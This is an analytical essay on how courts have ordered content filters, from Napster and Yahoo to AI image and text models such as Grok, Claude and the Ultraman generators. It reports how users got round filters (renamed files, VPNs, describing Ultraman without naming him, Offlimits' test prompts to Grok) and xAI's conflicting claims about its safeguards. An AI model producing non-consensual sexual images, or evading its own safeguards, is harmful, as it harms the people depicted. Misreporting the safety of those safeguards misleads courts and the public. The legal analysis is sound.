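The record companies wanted Napster to examine the contents of files instead of their names. Napster replied in April that its system did not read file contents and that the appeal court had limited its duties to what the existing system could do. It also said the proposed technologies were not yet workable. On 27 June, under a deadline from the court, it moved the whole service to audio fingerprinting. This identifies a recording by its sound, so changing the file name does not affect the match.

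The two events were less than three months apart. Napster may have been right in April about the technology then available, but a judge has reason to be sceptical when a company says it cannot do more. xAI has since made that claim about total compliance in the case over Grok.

The new filter still missed some listed songs, and Napster suspended file transfers on 1 July to improve it. Ten days later it asked Patel for permission to resume. In a statement that day, Napster (2001) said the system was now more than 99% effective at screening out listed works. Lessig, citing the hearing transcript, gives the figure as 99.4%. Patel refused, telling Napster that "the standard is, to get it down to zero".

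Neither account explains what the 99.4% was a percentage of. If it was a share of songs, and the list was still about as long as in April, the filter missed some 1,900 of them. If it was a share of files, some copies of a popular song might regularly have got past the filter even though it caught nearly all of the thousands available. Napster blamed the remaining failures on works with incorrect identifying information or faulty notices. If so, a few songs stayed easy to find while the rest were almost impossible to get.

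Lessig argued that if 99.4% was not good enough, the target was file-sharing technology rather than copyright infringement. Nobody can guarantee that people will always use a sharing system lawfully, so demanding perfection amounts to a ban, which also stops people from sharing music that is out of copyright or that its owners want to give away. In Patel's defence, she demanded zero infringement only for songs that the owners had listed, and she had watched Napster fall short for three months. Those are good reasons to keep pressing Napster to improve, but weaker reasons to stop all lawful sharing until the last few listed songs were gone.

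The appeal court upheld Patel's order in March 2002 and rejected complaints from both sides (Beezer, 2002, *A&M Records v. Napster*). It held that the copyright owners still had to supply file names, and that the order was not vague because Napster only had to search its own index for listed works. It also held that Patel could require the new filter because renamed files had got past the old one.

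Napster also objected to "zero tolerance". Beezer replied that the standard applied only to listed works and meant that Napster "must do everything feasible" to block them. Since Patel had found that Napster could do more, she could keep its file transfers shut down. In principle, a company can meet this standard without a perfect filter, because it can do everything feasible and still miss something. But Beezer did not say how to tell when a company has done everything feasible, and a filter that caught over 99% did not meet the standard.

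The appeal court had temporarily lifted the shutdown while it considered the case, but Napster never reopened the free service and went bankrupt in 2002. Lessig reports that Kazaa, the most popular replacement, claimed more than 100 million members by 2004. Kazaa had no central index like Napster's that a judge could order filtered. The shutdown therefore left people with a service that blocked fewer of the listed songs than Napster, which had blocked nearly all of them.

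### Seventy per cent of the French

A Paris judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, had faced a similar problem a few months before Patel's order. French law forbids the display of Nazi objects, and Yahoo's American auction site carried them. LICRA, an anti-racism group, and UEJF, a Jewish student group, sued. In May 2000 Gomez ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible" any access to these auctions from France. Yahoo said that no technology could do this, so Gomez asked three experts whether this was true. *Interim Court Order* (Gomez, 2000) sets out their answer and his decision of 20 November.

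Yahoo first had to know which visitors were in France. The French association of internet providers reported that 20.57% of connections through its members used addresses that did not look French. A survey had found that 87% of people who went online from home used one of those members. If the other 79.43% of connections were identifiable, Yahoo could recognise about 69% of French users (79.43% of 87%), which fits the experts' estimate of 70%. Many of the rest went online through AOL, which made them appear to be in Virginia, or through company networks based abroad. Some used "anonymizer" sites to hide their address.

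Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. They estimated that this would bring the success rate close to 90%. That would require about two-thirds of the unidentified 30% to answer truthfully, and they cited no test of whether people would. The third expert, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, pointed out that people could lie. He also thought the question invaded privacy and doubted that a French order could justify asking it of users worldwide.

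Yahoo could identify Nazi memorabilia more easily than it could identify French users. Sellers put "Nazi" in their descriptions because it attracted buyers, whereas Napster's users had been trying to avoid detection. The experts accepted that Yahoo could not exclude an object whose seller had not described it as Nazi. They also mentioned a cruder option, refusing every search containing "Nazi" from French users, which would have hidden history books along with the memorabilia.

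Gomez added that Yahoo could check the delivery address and refuse a sale to France, which would catch buyers who had lied about where they lived. He also noted that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it evidently trusted its ability to recognise them.

The judge thus accepted that a filter could be worth ordering even if it missed between 10% and 30% of French users. But he did not reduce his demands. He gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day until it complied "in full", and he never said whether catching 90% of French users would count as full compliance.

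The question became less pressing in January 2001, when Yahoo announced that it would bar Nazi items from its auctions altogether. Yahoo presented this as its own decision, though Gomez had recommended it, observing that the company already refused to list human organs, drugs and live animals. The French restriction thereby extended to Americans, who had a constitutional right to trade in the objects. A company that does not know how many errors a judge will forgive has good reason to prefer a worldwide ban, which does not require knowing where anyone lives.

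### All reasonable steps

A California judge stated more plainly that he did not expect perfection. Gary Fung ran isoHunt, a website that indexed torrents, the small files a program uses to find pieces of a film on other people's computers. Columbia Pictures and other studios sued, and the court found that over 90% of downloads through Fung's sites were linked to infringing material. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2010), the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered Fung to stop giving access to any work whose title the studios supplied. He had 14 days to act on the first list and 24 hours for each later one. Unlike Napster's opponents, the studios did not have to supply file names.

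The judge, Stephen Wilson, noted that a court may issue an injunction even if "absolutely perfect compliance is unattainable". A defendant who has taken "all reasonable steps" is not in contempt over technical or inadvertent violations. Fung could choose his own method but was responsible for making it work.

Wilson's standard resembles the "everything feasible" standard from the Napster appeal, but his order treated failures differently from Patel's. Patel stopped the service first and made Napster prove that it deserved to reopen. Under Wilson's order, Fung could keep running his sites, and the studios would have had to bring him back to court over a breach. Any remaining errors could therefore keep Napster closed, while Fung's might be excused.

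The order tolerated mistakes, but the appeal court still objected to the parts that were unclear. The order barred Fung from organising files by terms "widely known to be associated with copyright infringement", such as "screener", a preview copy sent out before a film's release. In *Columbia Pictures Industries v. Fung* (2013), the court held that this definition was too vague, because an ordinary person should be able to tell from an order exactly what it forbids. According to a summary from Willamette University (2013), the order also did not make clear which websites Fung could not collect torrents from and which groups of users he could not advertise to. The court rewrote the order to clarify his duties.

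The same court had evidence that Fung could filter, because isoHunt already used a program to sort torrents by words like "screener", and he personally removed fake and infected files. He closed the site in October 2013 under a settlement with the studios. The appeal ruling does not specify how many listed films he could have missed while still taking all reasonable steps.

### Blocks that only discourage

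In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the CJEU set a legal test that allows for imperfect blocking. The case concerned an Austrian order to block kino.to, a site that streamed films without permission. The court recognised that some customers would get round any block. It held that the internet provider's measures must prevent access or at least make it difficult, and must "seriously discourage" people from using the site. They must also be strictly targeted, so that customers looking for lawful information are not affected. The provider can avoid a penalty by showing that it took all reasonable measures, and customers must be able to challenge the block in court.

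These requirements can conflict. A domain block may be too easy to evade to discourage enough people, while an address block may cut off too many lawful sites to count as targeted. The judgment does not quantify either requirement, but it does at least take lawful users' losses into account, whereas Patel's demand for zero had no equivalent limit.

English judges turned these principles into a more practical list. In *Cartier v BSkyB* (2014), the luxury goods group that owns Cartier and Montblanc asked the High Court to make the main internet providers block six websites selling counterfeits. Mr Justice Arnold held that the claimant first had to establish four things:

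1. The internet provider is an intermediary.
2. The operator of the website is infringing the claimant's trade marks.
3. The operator uses the provider's services to do so.
4. The provider knows about it.

Even then, the block had to be necessary, effective, dissuasive and proportionate. It could not be unduly complicated or costly, or create barriers to lawful trade. Arnold considered what other measures were available, how much the block would cost and whether customers would move to another website. In an earlier case, about the site Newzbin2, he had said a block would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

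Arnold also required two safeguards. On the page that replaced a blocked site, providers had to name whoever had obtained the order and explain that those affected could ask the court to change it. The order also needed an end date, so that the block would lapse unless someone justified keeping it. Both would have helped the people whom providers blocked without explanation in Pennsylvania and Italy.

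The UK Supreme Court added a further restraint in 2018 by ruling that the trade mark owner, not the internet provider, should normally pay to put the block in place. An owner who has to pay for each block has less reason to ask for one that few people will notice.

### What users did next

Economists have tried to find out whether a block "seriously discourages" people. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015) and *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. They used records of the websites that a panel of British internet users visited before and after each round. They compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not, so that a general rise in the popularity of Netflix, for instance, would not be mistaken for an effect of the blocks.

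| Blocks | Sites | What happened among people who had used them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | No clear rise in lawful viewing; people moved to other pirate sites, copies of The Pirate Bay and VPNs |
| October and November 2013 | 19 | Use of paid streaming sites rose by about 12% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90% and total piracy by about 22%; use of paid streaming sites rose by about 6% |

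A VPN routes a customer's traffic through another computer, often abroad, so that the internet provider cannot see which site the customer is visiting.

The last row contains two measures of success. The block stopped about nine-tenths of visits to the listed sites, but these users' total piracy fell by only about a fifth. A court that looked only at the first figure would greatly overestimate the order's effect on piracy.

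The authors' research centre received funding from the film industry's trade association, which favours blocking. That is a reason for caution, though the same authors reported that the first block had not worked. Their comparison assumes that, without the blocks, users and non-users of pirate sites would have changed their habits in similar ways. The 2013 results give this assumption some support. The heaviest users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid streaming by about 24%, and the lightest users by less than 4%, as one would expect if the blocks caused the increase.

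Dutch research on The Pirate Bay agrees with the first row. Two large internet providers, Ziggo and XS4ALL, had to block the site from early 2012, and others followed. In *Baywatch* (2014), Joost Poort, Jorna Leenheer and colleagues surveyed consumers and separately tracked Dutch computers sharing files over BitTorrent. A small group said they had stopped or reduced their downloading. But the study found no lasting fall in the share of the population that downloaded from illegal sources, because people learned to get round the block and new downloaders appeared.

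In January 2014 a Dutch appeal court lifted the blocking order against Ziggo and XS4ALL, partly because the block was ineffective. Dutch courts later reinstated it. The disagreement was partly about the block's purpose, since a block that sends people to another site succeeds in keeping them off the first one but doesn't reduce piracy.

Closing a site is not necessarily more effective than blocking it. German police shut kino.to in 2011, three years before the ruling in *UPC Telekabel*. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018) that piracy among German users fell only briefly. Users moved to other sites and spread their visits across more sites than before, which would make the next closure less effective.

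In 2024, Danaher, Smith, Telang and Liron Sivan reported that blocking large groups of sites in India and Brazil had increased visits to lawful services, which is consistent with the later British rounds. The study of Italy's Piracy Shield does not settle the matter because it tracked where streams moved, not how many people watched them.

### Why one block fails and fifty-three work

The number of remaining substitutes explains most of the difference between these results. Someone who finds a site blocked can get round the block or find a substitute, and will usually do whichever is easier. If *v* is the effort of getting round the block and *s* is the effort of finding a substitute, the block adds only the smaller of the two, min(*v*, *s*). People give up when that effort is more trouble than using the lawful alternative.

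When British providers blocked The Pirate Bay alone, *s* was close to zero, because a search would bring up a similar site within seconds. Blocking 53 sites at once raised *s* considerably. It did not change *v*, since one VPN opens all 53, so there is a limit to what a longer list can achieve. A better filter raises *v* but not *s*. Napster's fingerprints made *v* very high, but users switched to Kazaa. Someone refused by a commercial chatbot could similarly switch to an open-weight model.

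The effect of a block also depends on what people can get lawfully. In 2001 there were few convenient ways to buy a single song online, but by 2014 a British viewer could subscribe to Netflix for a few pounds a month. An equally strong block would probably have led fewer people to switch to lawful sources in 2001.

### Casual and determined users

These averages combine casual users, who do something else if the obvious route fails, with determined users, who keep trying. The British results suggest that heavy users are not always determined, since the people who had visited the blocked sites most also increased their lawful viewing most. Many of them had apparently used the blocked sites for convenience.

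A filter's success rate normally describes single attempts, so it is a fair guide to the casual user's chances and a poor guide to the determined user's. Suppose that a filter misses 0.6% of attempts, as Napster's may have done, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting through at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.994^*n*.

If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of getting past the filter and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures can be too high or too low. Someone searching for a song whose fingerprint is correctly on file will fail however many copies they try. But people also learn from failure, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first.

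How much it matters that some people get round a filter depends on the harm. A record company loses at most one sale to each person who gets through, so a filter that stops nine people in ten prevents most of the loss. The false advertisement about the woman on Publi24 was different, because other sites had already copied it when Russmedia deleted it. If the result of one successful attempt can be copied without limit, a filter that stops 99% of attempts may prevent very little of the harm.

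Determined users also make it easier for casual ones to get round a filter. A programmer had to write the Pig Latin encoder, but anyone could use it without skill, and the same was true of the copies of The Pirate Bay that appeared after the British block. Napster tried to limit this by deleting messages on its bulletin boards that explained how to beat the filter and by stopping people from posting there anonymously, but it could not delete the same advice from other websites.

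## What have courts ordered AI companies to stop their models producing?

Courts in China, the United States and the Netherlands have ordered AI companies to stop their services from producing certain material, including a Japanese superhero, song lyrics, and sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented. The orders differ most in how often a model may still produce the banned material. Anthropic only has to keep its filters as effective as they were, while xAI's order comes close to allowing no failures at all, the standard that kept Napster closed.

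### Tiga gets past the filter

Ultraman is a giant hero from a science fiction franchise that began on Japanese television in 1966. Tsuburaya Productions owns the franchise and licenses it in China through Shanghai Character License Administrative (SCLA). In late December 2023, SCLA found that a Chinese image generator, which the court later called "Tab" to keep it anonymous, would draw Ultraman on request. A user who typed his name got a picture identical to an existing one and could then ask for a version with long hair, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*. SCLA sued, and on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held Tab's operator liable for copyright infringement. The ruling came one month and three days after the case began, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

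Tab's operator had connected its website to a model built by another company, so it argued that the 2023 Chinese measures on generative AI did not apply to it. The judges disagreed, because the measures treat anyone who offers a generative AI service through a programming interface as a provider. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the fault, for example by training the model further. The operator presumably could not retrain another company's model, but it could filter users' prompts and the model's replies.

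When the operator received the court papers, it started by filtering users' prompts, blocking "Ultraman" and every phrase containing the word. But users could still get a picture of Tiga, one of the franchise's characters, by typing his name, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* SCLA showed at trial that related words still worked.

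Word lists had failed in much the same way in India and at Napster. They are even harder to use with an image model, because training links words to pictures and nobody has a list of those links. Even if the operator had blocked the name of every character in the franchise, a user might still have generated the hero by describing a silver and red giant with a light on his chest.

The court's formal order required the operator to take technical measures to prevent users from generating infringing images. The judges' reasons went into more detail, but lawyers have summarised them differently, so it is not entirely clear how much prevention the court required. King & Wood Mallesons report that Tab must no longer produce a substantially similar picture for any Ultraman-related prompt. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* reports that users must be able to use Ultraman-related words normally,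 but that the resulting images must not be substantially similar to the originals.

On HFG's reading, the operator's word block made both kinds of error. It let Tiga through, and it also refused lawful requests, such as one from a fan who wanted a new hero in the spirit of Ultraman. But "normally" may instead limit the duty to ordinary requests, so that the operator would not be at fault if a determined user tricked the system. The first meaning protects users from false refusals and the second protects the operator, but King & Wood Mallesons' version does neither.

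The operator could satisfy any of these versions better by checking generated images than by checking the words in prompts. It would compare each image with known images of Ultraman and withhold those that were too similar. This needs no access to the model, catches users who describe Ultraman without naming him, and still allows the same words to be used for other purposes. Someone would still have to set the similarity threshold, because a program can only calculate a score, and whether an image is "substantially similar" is a legal judgement.

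The court was much more lenient on damages, awarding SCLA 10,000 of the 300,000 yuan it asked for. The judges faulted the operator for having no complaints channel, not warning users about copyright and not labelling its pictures as AI-generated. They counted in its favour that it had quickly tried to add a filter and that only paying members could get the images. They also said that it would be "unwise to overburden service providers" while the industry was young, and that providers should take "reasonable and affordable precautions". These remarks are hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent every similar image. The judges most likely considered the operator's fault when they set damages, but only the result when they told it to stop.

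SCLA failed to get its pictures removed from the training data because the operator had not trained the model. On 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment, it sued another company, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, which uses SCLA's Chinese name. This company's users could upload pictures of a character to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing model to draw a particular subject, and then share the add-on with others.

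The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for SCLA in September 2024, and an appeal court agreed in December. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) write in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the platform had to delete the Ultraman pictures and add-ons that users had published, stop offering those add-ons, take measures to "effectively prevent" infringement, and pay 30,000 yuan. Hogan Lovells reports that the judges accepted that the platform had not made the pictures itself, but held that it had contributed to the infringement by not taking reasonable care. They rejected its claim to the protection Chinese law gives companies that host other people's material.

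Part of this order is an ordinary takedown. A court can have an add-on deleted because it is a separate file with an owner. Deleting it does not remove what a general model has learned about Ultraman, which is spread through the model's parameters. In November 2025 a Shanghai district court ruled on another platform where users shared add-ons, in a case about an add-on for an animated character called Medusa. It held the user who had trained the add-on liable, but not the platform, because the platform had met its duty of care.

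### Keeping the filters that already exist

The American order began as an agreement between the parties. In October 2023 eight music publishers, including Concord and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic over song lyrics. They claimed rights in millions of songs and listed 500 of them. They later asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Anthropic to maintain its existing guardrails and barring it from training future models on unauthorised copies of their lyrics. In December 2024, a month after the hearing, the two sides reached an agreement on guardrails. Judge Eumi Lee signed it on 2 January 2025, making it a court order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025).

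Anthropic must keep the guardrails on its current models and products, and must apply guardrails to the input and output of new ones "in a manner consistent with" those it already has. It may change how the guardrails work as long as the change does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. Anthropic had adopted these measures voluntarily, but it lost the freedom to weaken them when the judge signed the agreement. The refusals became compulsory even though no court had found that any of Claude's answers infringed copyright, and the agreement states that Anthropic admitted nothing.

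This standard compares the filters with their own past performance. If they stopped nine requests in ten when the parties signed, Anthropic complies by continuing to stop about nine in ten. The company does not need a perfect filter, and it can replace an old method with a better one without asking permission. But the order does not describe the guardrails or record how well they worked. To decide whether a change had "materially" diminished their efficacy, a judge would first need evidence of their original performance, and the parties could easily disagree about which requests to test.

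New models make the comparison harder. A larger model may have memorised more lyrics than its predecessor, so the same filter lets more through. It may also follow roundabout instructions that an older model would have misunderstood. Anthropic might then have to change the filter to get the same result. In the order, "consistent" could mean either the same filter or the same result, although the publishers obviously care about the result.

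If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing at any time during the lawsuit. Anthropic has to respond "expeditiously" and investigate, and the publishers have to cooperate. Anthropic must then explain in detail, in writing, when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not. The publishers can ask the judge to step in quickly at any stage. The order sets no fixed penalty but lets the court enforce the agreement by "all lawful and appropriate means".

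This procedure suits a model better than notice and takedown would. Removing one answer does not stop the model from producing similar ones, but engineers can work on the fault if publishers report that a certain kind of request reliably produces lyrics. Anthropic can also refuse to act on a notice it thinks is wrong, whereas India's search engines had to delete whatever the nodal agency passed on. The procedure's weakness is that the publishers have to find the failures themselves, because the order does not require Anthropic to test its guardrails or report the results.

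The agreed order does not protect users from unnecessary refusals. It lets Anthropic expand its guardrails without limit, so a filter that refused to quote a nineteenth-century hymn or discuss what a chorus means would still comply. The publishers have no reason to object to such refusals, and the people who would object were not parties to the case.

The agreement did not settle the argument about training. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Germany over that issue. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright by using song lyrics to train its models, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. If the infringement happens in training, an output filter cannot remedy it, even if the filter catches every lyric. The provider would need a licence or a model trained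 without the songs.

### Sexual images without consent

The Dutch case concerned much more serious harm. On about 29 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted there. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the next eleven days, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. X limited image generation to paying users on about 9 January and announced further restrictions on the 14th. Two days later The Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis.

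*Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run X because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. A judge in Amsterdam heard the case on 12 March 2026 and granted the injunctions two weeks later. Tech Policy Press calls this the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over AI-generated sexual abuse content.

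The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) imposes two bans on xAI. It may not generate or distribute sexual images using a function that wholly or partly undresses people who live in the Netherlands, unless they have expressly consented. It also may not produce, distribute, offer, publicly display or possess child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands, as Dutch law defines it. xAI must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. The companies behind X may not offer Grok there while Grok is in breach, so the order can have some of the effect of a shutdown.

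The judge based the bans on different laws. Editing a picture to undress a real person uses that person's personal data, so the judge applied the GDPR, the same law that made Russmedia responsible for an advertisement it had not written. The GDPR does not cover a fictional child, whose image may contain nobody's data. For those images, the judge relied on a general Dutch rule against conduct that society considers improper.

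xAI argued that users made the images and only "used Grok as a tool". The judge replied that a court can order a company to prevent harm without first deciding whether the company is liable for it. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to stop the images. The judgment calls xAI an "internet intermediary", an odd description of a company that trains the system and generates the pictures. But the label did it no good. The website-blocking cases had already established that courts can order innocent intermediaries to act, and xAI has far more control over Grok's pictures than an internet provider has over a stranger's website.

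### "Impossible" and "no guarantee"

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the dispute was about whether their safeguards worked. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material. On 9 March, after the two sides met, Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video that placed the person in a sexual context. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking for consent.

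Offlimits also generated pictures of a fictional girl, whom it described as about fourteen. One was clearly sexualised but showed no explicit nudity, and the judge did not decide whether it was illegal. For the judge, it was enough that users could get Grok to produce images close to the legal limit, where legality would depend on context.

The test was small, and Offlimits did not have to establish how many requests Grok had refused before it complied, so the few successes show little about the failure rate. They are still good evidence against the companies' own claim, because one example is enough to disprove a claim that a system cannot produce something. The same example would not have disproved a claim to stop 99% of attempts.

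The companies replied that they had tried Offlimits' prompts themselves and that Grok had refused. The judge was right to give this little weight. They tested the version of Grok built into X, but people could also use Grok through its website and a separate app, and the judge noted that the January safeguards did not seem to apply to the app. Models also respond differently to the same request at different times. The companies added that they had not tried prompts that gave an age under eighteen, because such prompts are prohibited. That reason is understandable, but without the test they had no evidence for their most important claim.

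The companies told the judge that their safeguards made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge pointed out that these statements conflict.

The second statement is much more credible, given how trained refusals and classifiers work, and xAI might have built a reasonable defence on it. It could have disclosed how often its safeguards failed and asked for an order to take all reasonable steps, like the one Gary Fung got in California. Instead it insisted there was no problem. The judge held xAI to that claim, observing that companies that really had made the images impossible would never have to pay a penalty.

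That reply does not answer the technical objection. Even if a company does everything feasible, its model may still produce a prohibited image, and the order makes no exception for that. A better justification for the order is that xAI can stop Grok from editing photographs of people altogether, which needs no classifier, and keep the rest of the chatbot. Napster had no comparable option, since sharing music was its whole service. The argument is weaker for fictional children, because any model that can draw people might be led to draw a sexualised child. To guarantee that this never happened, xAI might have to switch off image generation in the Netherlands.

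The judge also required the companies to prove that their safeguards were effective once Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt about them. This is sensible in an urgent hearing about a system whose internal tests only the defendant can see. But it meant that the court never established how well Grok's safeguards worked, and the order sets no figure for measuring later improvement.

Lawful images did not come up in the case. The order bans undressing people only without their consent, but Grok cannot determine from a photograph whether the subject consented. xAI therefore has to build a way to verify consent or refuse everyone, which is cheaper. Refusing everyone would stop a professional model from editing her own portfolio with Grok. That loss is probably modest, since such people can use ordinary editing software, and it is certainly smaller than the loss of a million websites in Pennsylvania.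 But a cautious filter could also refuse swimwear catalogues, medical illustrations or paintings.

### A Dutch ban with effects abroad

Offlimits (2026) announced the day after the judgment that Grok could no longer offer the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where victims live. Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*, reports the same argument more cautiously, writing that X would "effectively" have to disable the function worldwide.

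According to the headnote of the Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the judge limited the ban on the function to images of people who live in the Netherlands and to images made or distributed there. But the ban protects Dutch residents wherever the user is. If someone in Brazil uploads a photograph of a woman living in Utrecht, the ban still applies, because the judge held that the harm occurs in the Netherlands.

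Blocking Dutch users would therefore not be enough. Yahoo only had to work out where its visitors were, but xAI would have to work out where the person in a photograph lives, and it usually can't tell that from the picture. If it can't check consent either, the only safe course is to refuse such edits for everybody.

This reasoning does not extend to the ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies only to conduct in the Netherlands. The judge also declined, for lack of jurisdiction, to rule on whether X's American company could distribute images of fictional people outside the country. These limits may make little practical difference, because such material is illegal in many other places and xAI says it wants to prevent it everywhere.

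### One image or a thousand

Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) and Offlimits both gave the penalty as €100,000 a day, but the judgment sets that amount separately for each of the three companies, up to €10 million each. If all three were in breach at once, they would owe €300,000 a day and reach a combined limit of €30 million after 100 days. xAI can also incur its penalty if it doesn't explain to Offlimits how it has complied.

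A daily penalty has a strange effect on a filter that makes mistakes, because a day with one prohibited image costs as much as a day with a thousand. Suppose that Grok lets through an average of *m* prohibited images a day and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance of a day with no failure is then

e^(−*m*).

| Average prohibited images a day | Chance of a day with none | Expected penalty per company over 100 days |
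|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Practically zero | €10 million |
| 10 | About 0.005% | €10 million |
| 1 | About 37% | €6.3 million |
| 0.1 | About 90% | €1 million |

xAI would owe the same penalty for a day with 10 failures as for a day with 1,000, even though the reduction would spare 99% of the victims. It would save money only on days with no failures at all. The penalty therefore gives xAI much more reason to remove the function than to improve the filter gradually. The judge may have wanted that for images like these, but the same kind of penalty would be a bad fit for an order about lyrics, because most people would prefer a chatbot with a good filter to no chatbot.

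The calculation assumes that every failure is discovered, but many of these images stay on the user's device, and Offlimits would have to learn of them before it could demand payment. The order's wording leaves some doubt about what Offlimits would have to show. It prohibits generating the images, which suggests that somebody must have made one. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes the restriction on X as lasting as long as people can still exploit Grok to make illicit content. On that reading, a test that produced such an image would prove a breach even if no member of the public had made a similar one. The judge's treatment of the 9 March video partly supports this reading, because the judge objected to the missing consent check and did not ask whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

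There appears to be no public record of an appeal, a penalty payment or a later test of Grok under the order. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X and Grok in January 2026 and had not finished it by 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Dutch court took about five weeks from application to judgment. It was faster partly because it had the easier task of deciding whether there was enough doubt about the safeguards to justify an order.

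### A claim about one person

Jess Asato, a British Labour member of parliament, is seeking a narrower order against the same company. After she criticised Musk and Grok in public, users prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her. She sued xAI in the High Court in London in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). In July she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The court has not yet decided the case.

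An order about one face gives engineers a more definite target than an order about everyone in the Netherlands. xAI could compare uploaded photographs and finished pictures with reference images of Asato, much as Google was to look for Max Mosley's nine photographs. An order covering only sexualised images would barely affect other users, but one covering every manipulated image would also stop a cartoonist from putting a politician in a clown suit. Because the measure would be "permanent", xAI would have to carry it over to every later version of Grok, as Anthropic must with its guardrails.

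### How the orders compare

The orders range in scope from single items to whole categories. The Guangzhou order covers one franchise and anything substantially similar to it, which is a visual version of the equivalent content that European courts can order platforms to remove. The agreement with Anthropic covers a catalogue. The CJEU would not let a court make Scarlet inspect all its traffic for works in SABAM's catalogue, but a chatbot provider already has to process every request to answer it. The Amsterdam order covers two categories, one of which depends on consent, which the image does not show.

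In Guangzhou and Amsterdam, the claimants proved their cases by typing requests and keeping the results. Such evidence is inexpensive to gather and requires no access to the company's records. Neither court asked how often the requests succeeded, which would have been irrelevant if even one success was unacceptable. Frequency does matter under Anthropic's agreement, because deciding whether a filter has become materially worse requires counting its failures.

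None of the orders sets a limit on false refusals. HFG's reading of the Guangzhou judgment comes closest, since it would keep Ultraman-related words usable. Unlike the British blocking orders, these orders also give wrongly refused users no way to go back to court.

| Order | What the service must not produce | How well prevention must work | Evidence of failure | Penalty | How failures are to be corrected |
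|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou, February 2024 | Images substantially similar to the Ultraman works | No such image from Ultraman-related prompts, possibly only in normal use | SCLA still obtained images with related words | 10,000 yuan in damages; no daily penalty | The operator must add technical measures |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou, September 2024, upheld in December | Published Ultraman images and add-ons, and further infringements | Measures must "effectively prevent" infringement | Users had made and shared add-ons that drew the character | 30,000 yuan in damages | The platform must delete the images and add-ons and stop offering them |
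| *Concord v. Anthropic*, California, January 2025 | The publishers' lyrics, in whole or part, and works derived from them | No material loss of efficacy compared with existing guardrails | None required, because the parties agreed | No fixed sum; the court can enforce the agreement | The publishers send a notice; Anthropic investigates and replies; either answer can go before the judge |
| *Offlimits v. xAI*, Amsterdam, March 2026 | Sexual images that undress Dutch residents without consent; child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands | No prohibited image at all | Offlimits generated a video and images on 9 March | €100,000 a day for each of three companies, up to €10 million each | xAI must explain in writing how it complied; X may not offer Grok during a breach |

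## What do laws require models to refuse, and how is compliance tested?

The judges in Guangzhou, California and Amsterdam each dealt with one provider and one complaint. In 2026 India, the United Kingdom and the European Union adopted rules for whole classes of providers, mostly about faked and sexual images. All three sets of rules rely on reasonable safeguards, and none sets a maximum failure rate. China's national standard for generative AI, which also covers text, includes a test in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a sample of permitted ones. It is the only one of these rules that counts false refusals.

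### India's rules on synthetic media

On 10 February 2026, India's IT ministry amended the rules that online companies must follow to keep their protection from liability for users' material. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists the main changes, including labels on synthetic material, a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content once someone has flagged it, and wider duties to detect such content proactively.

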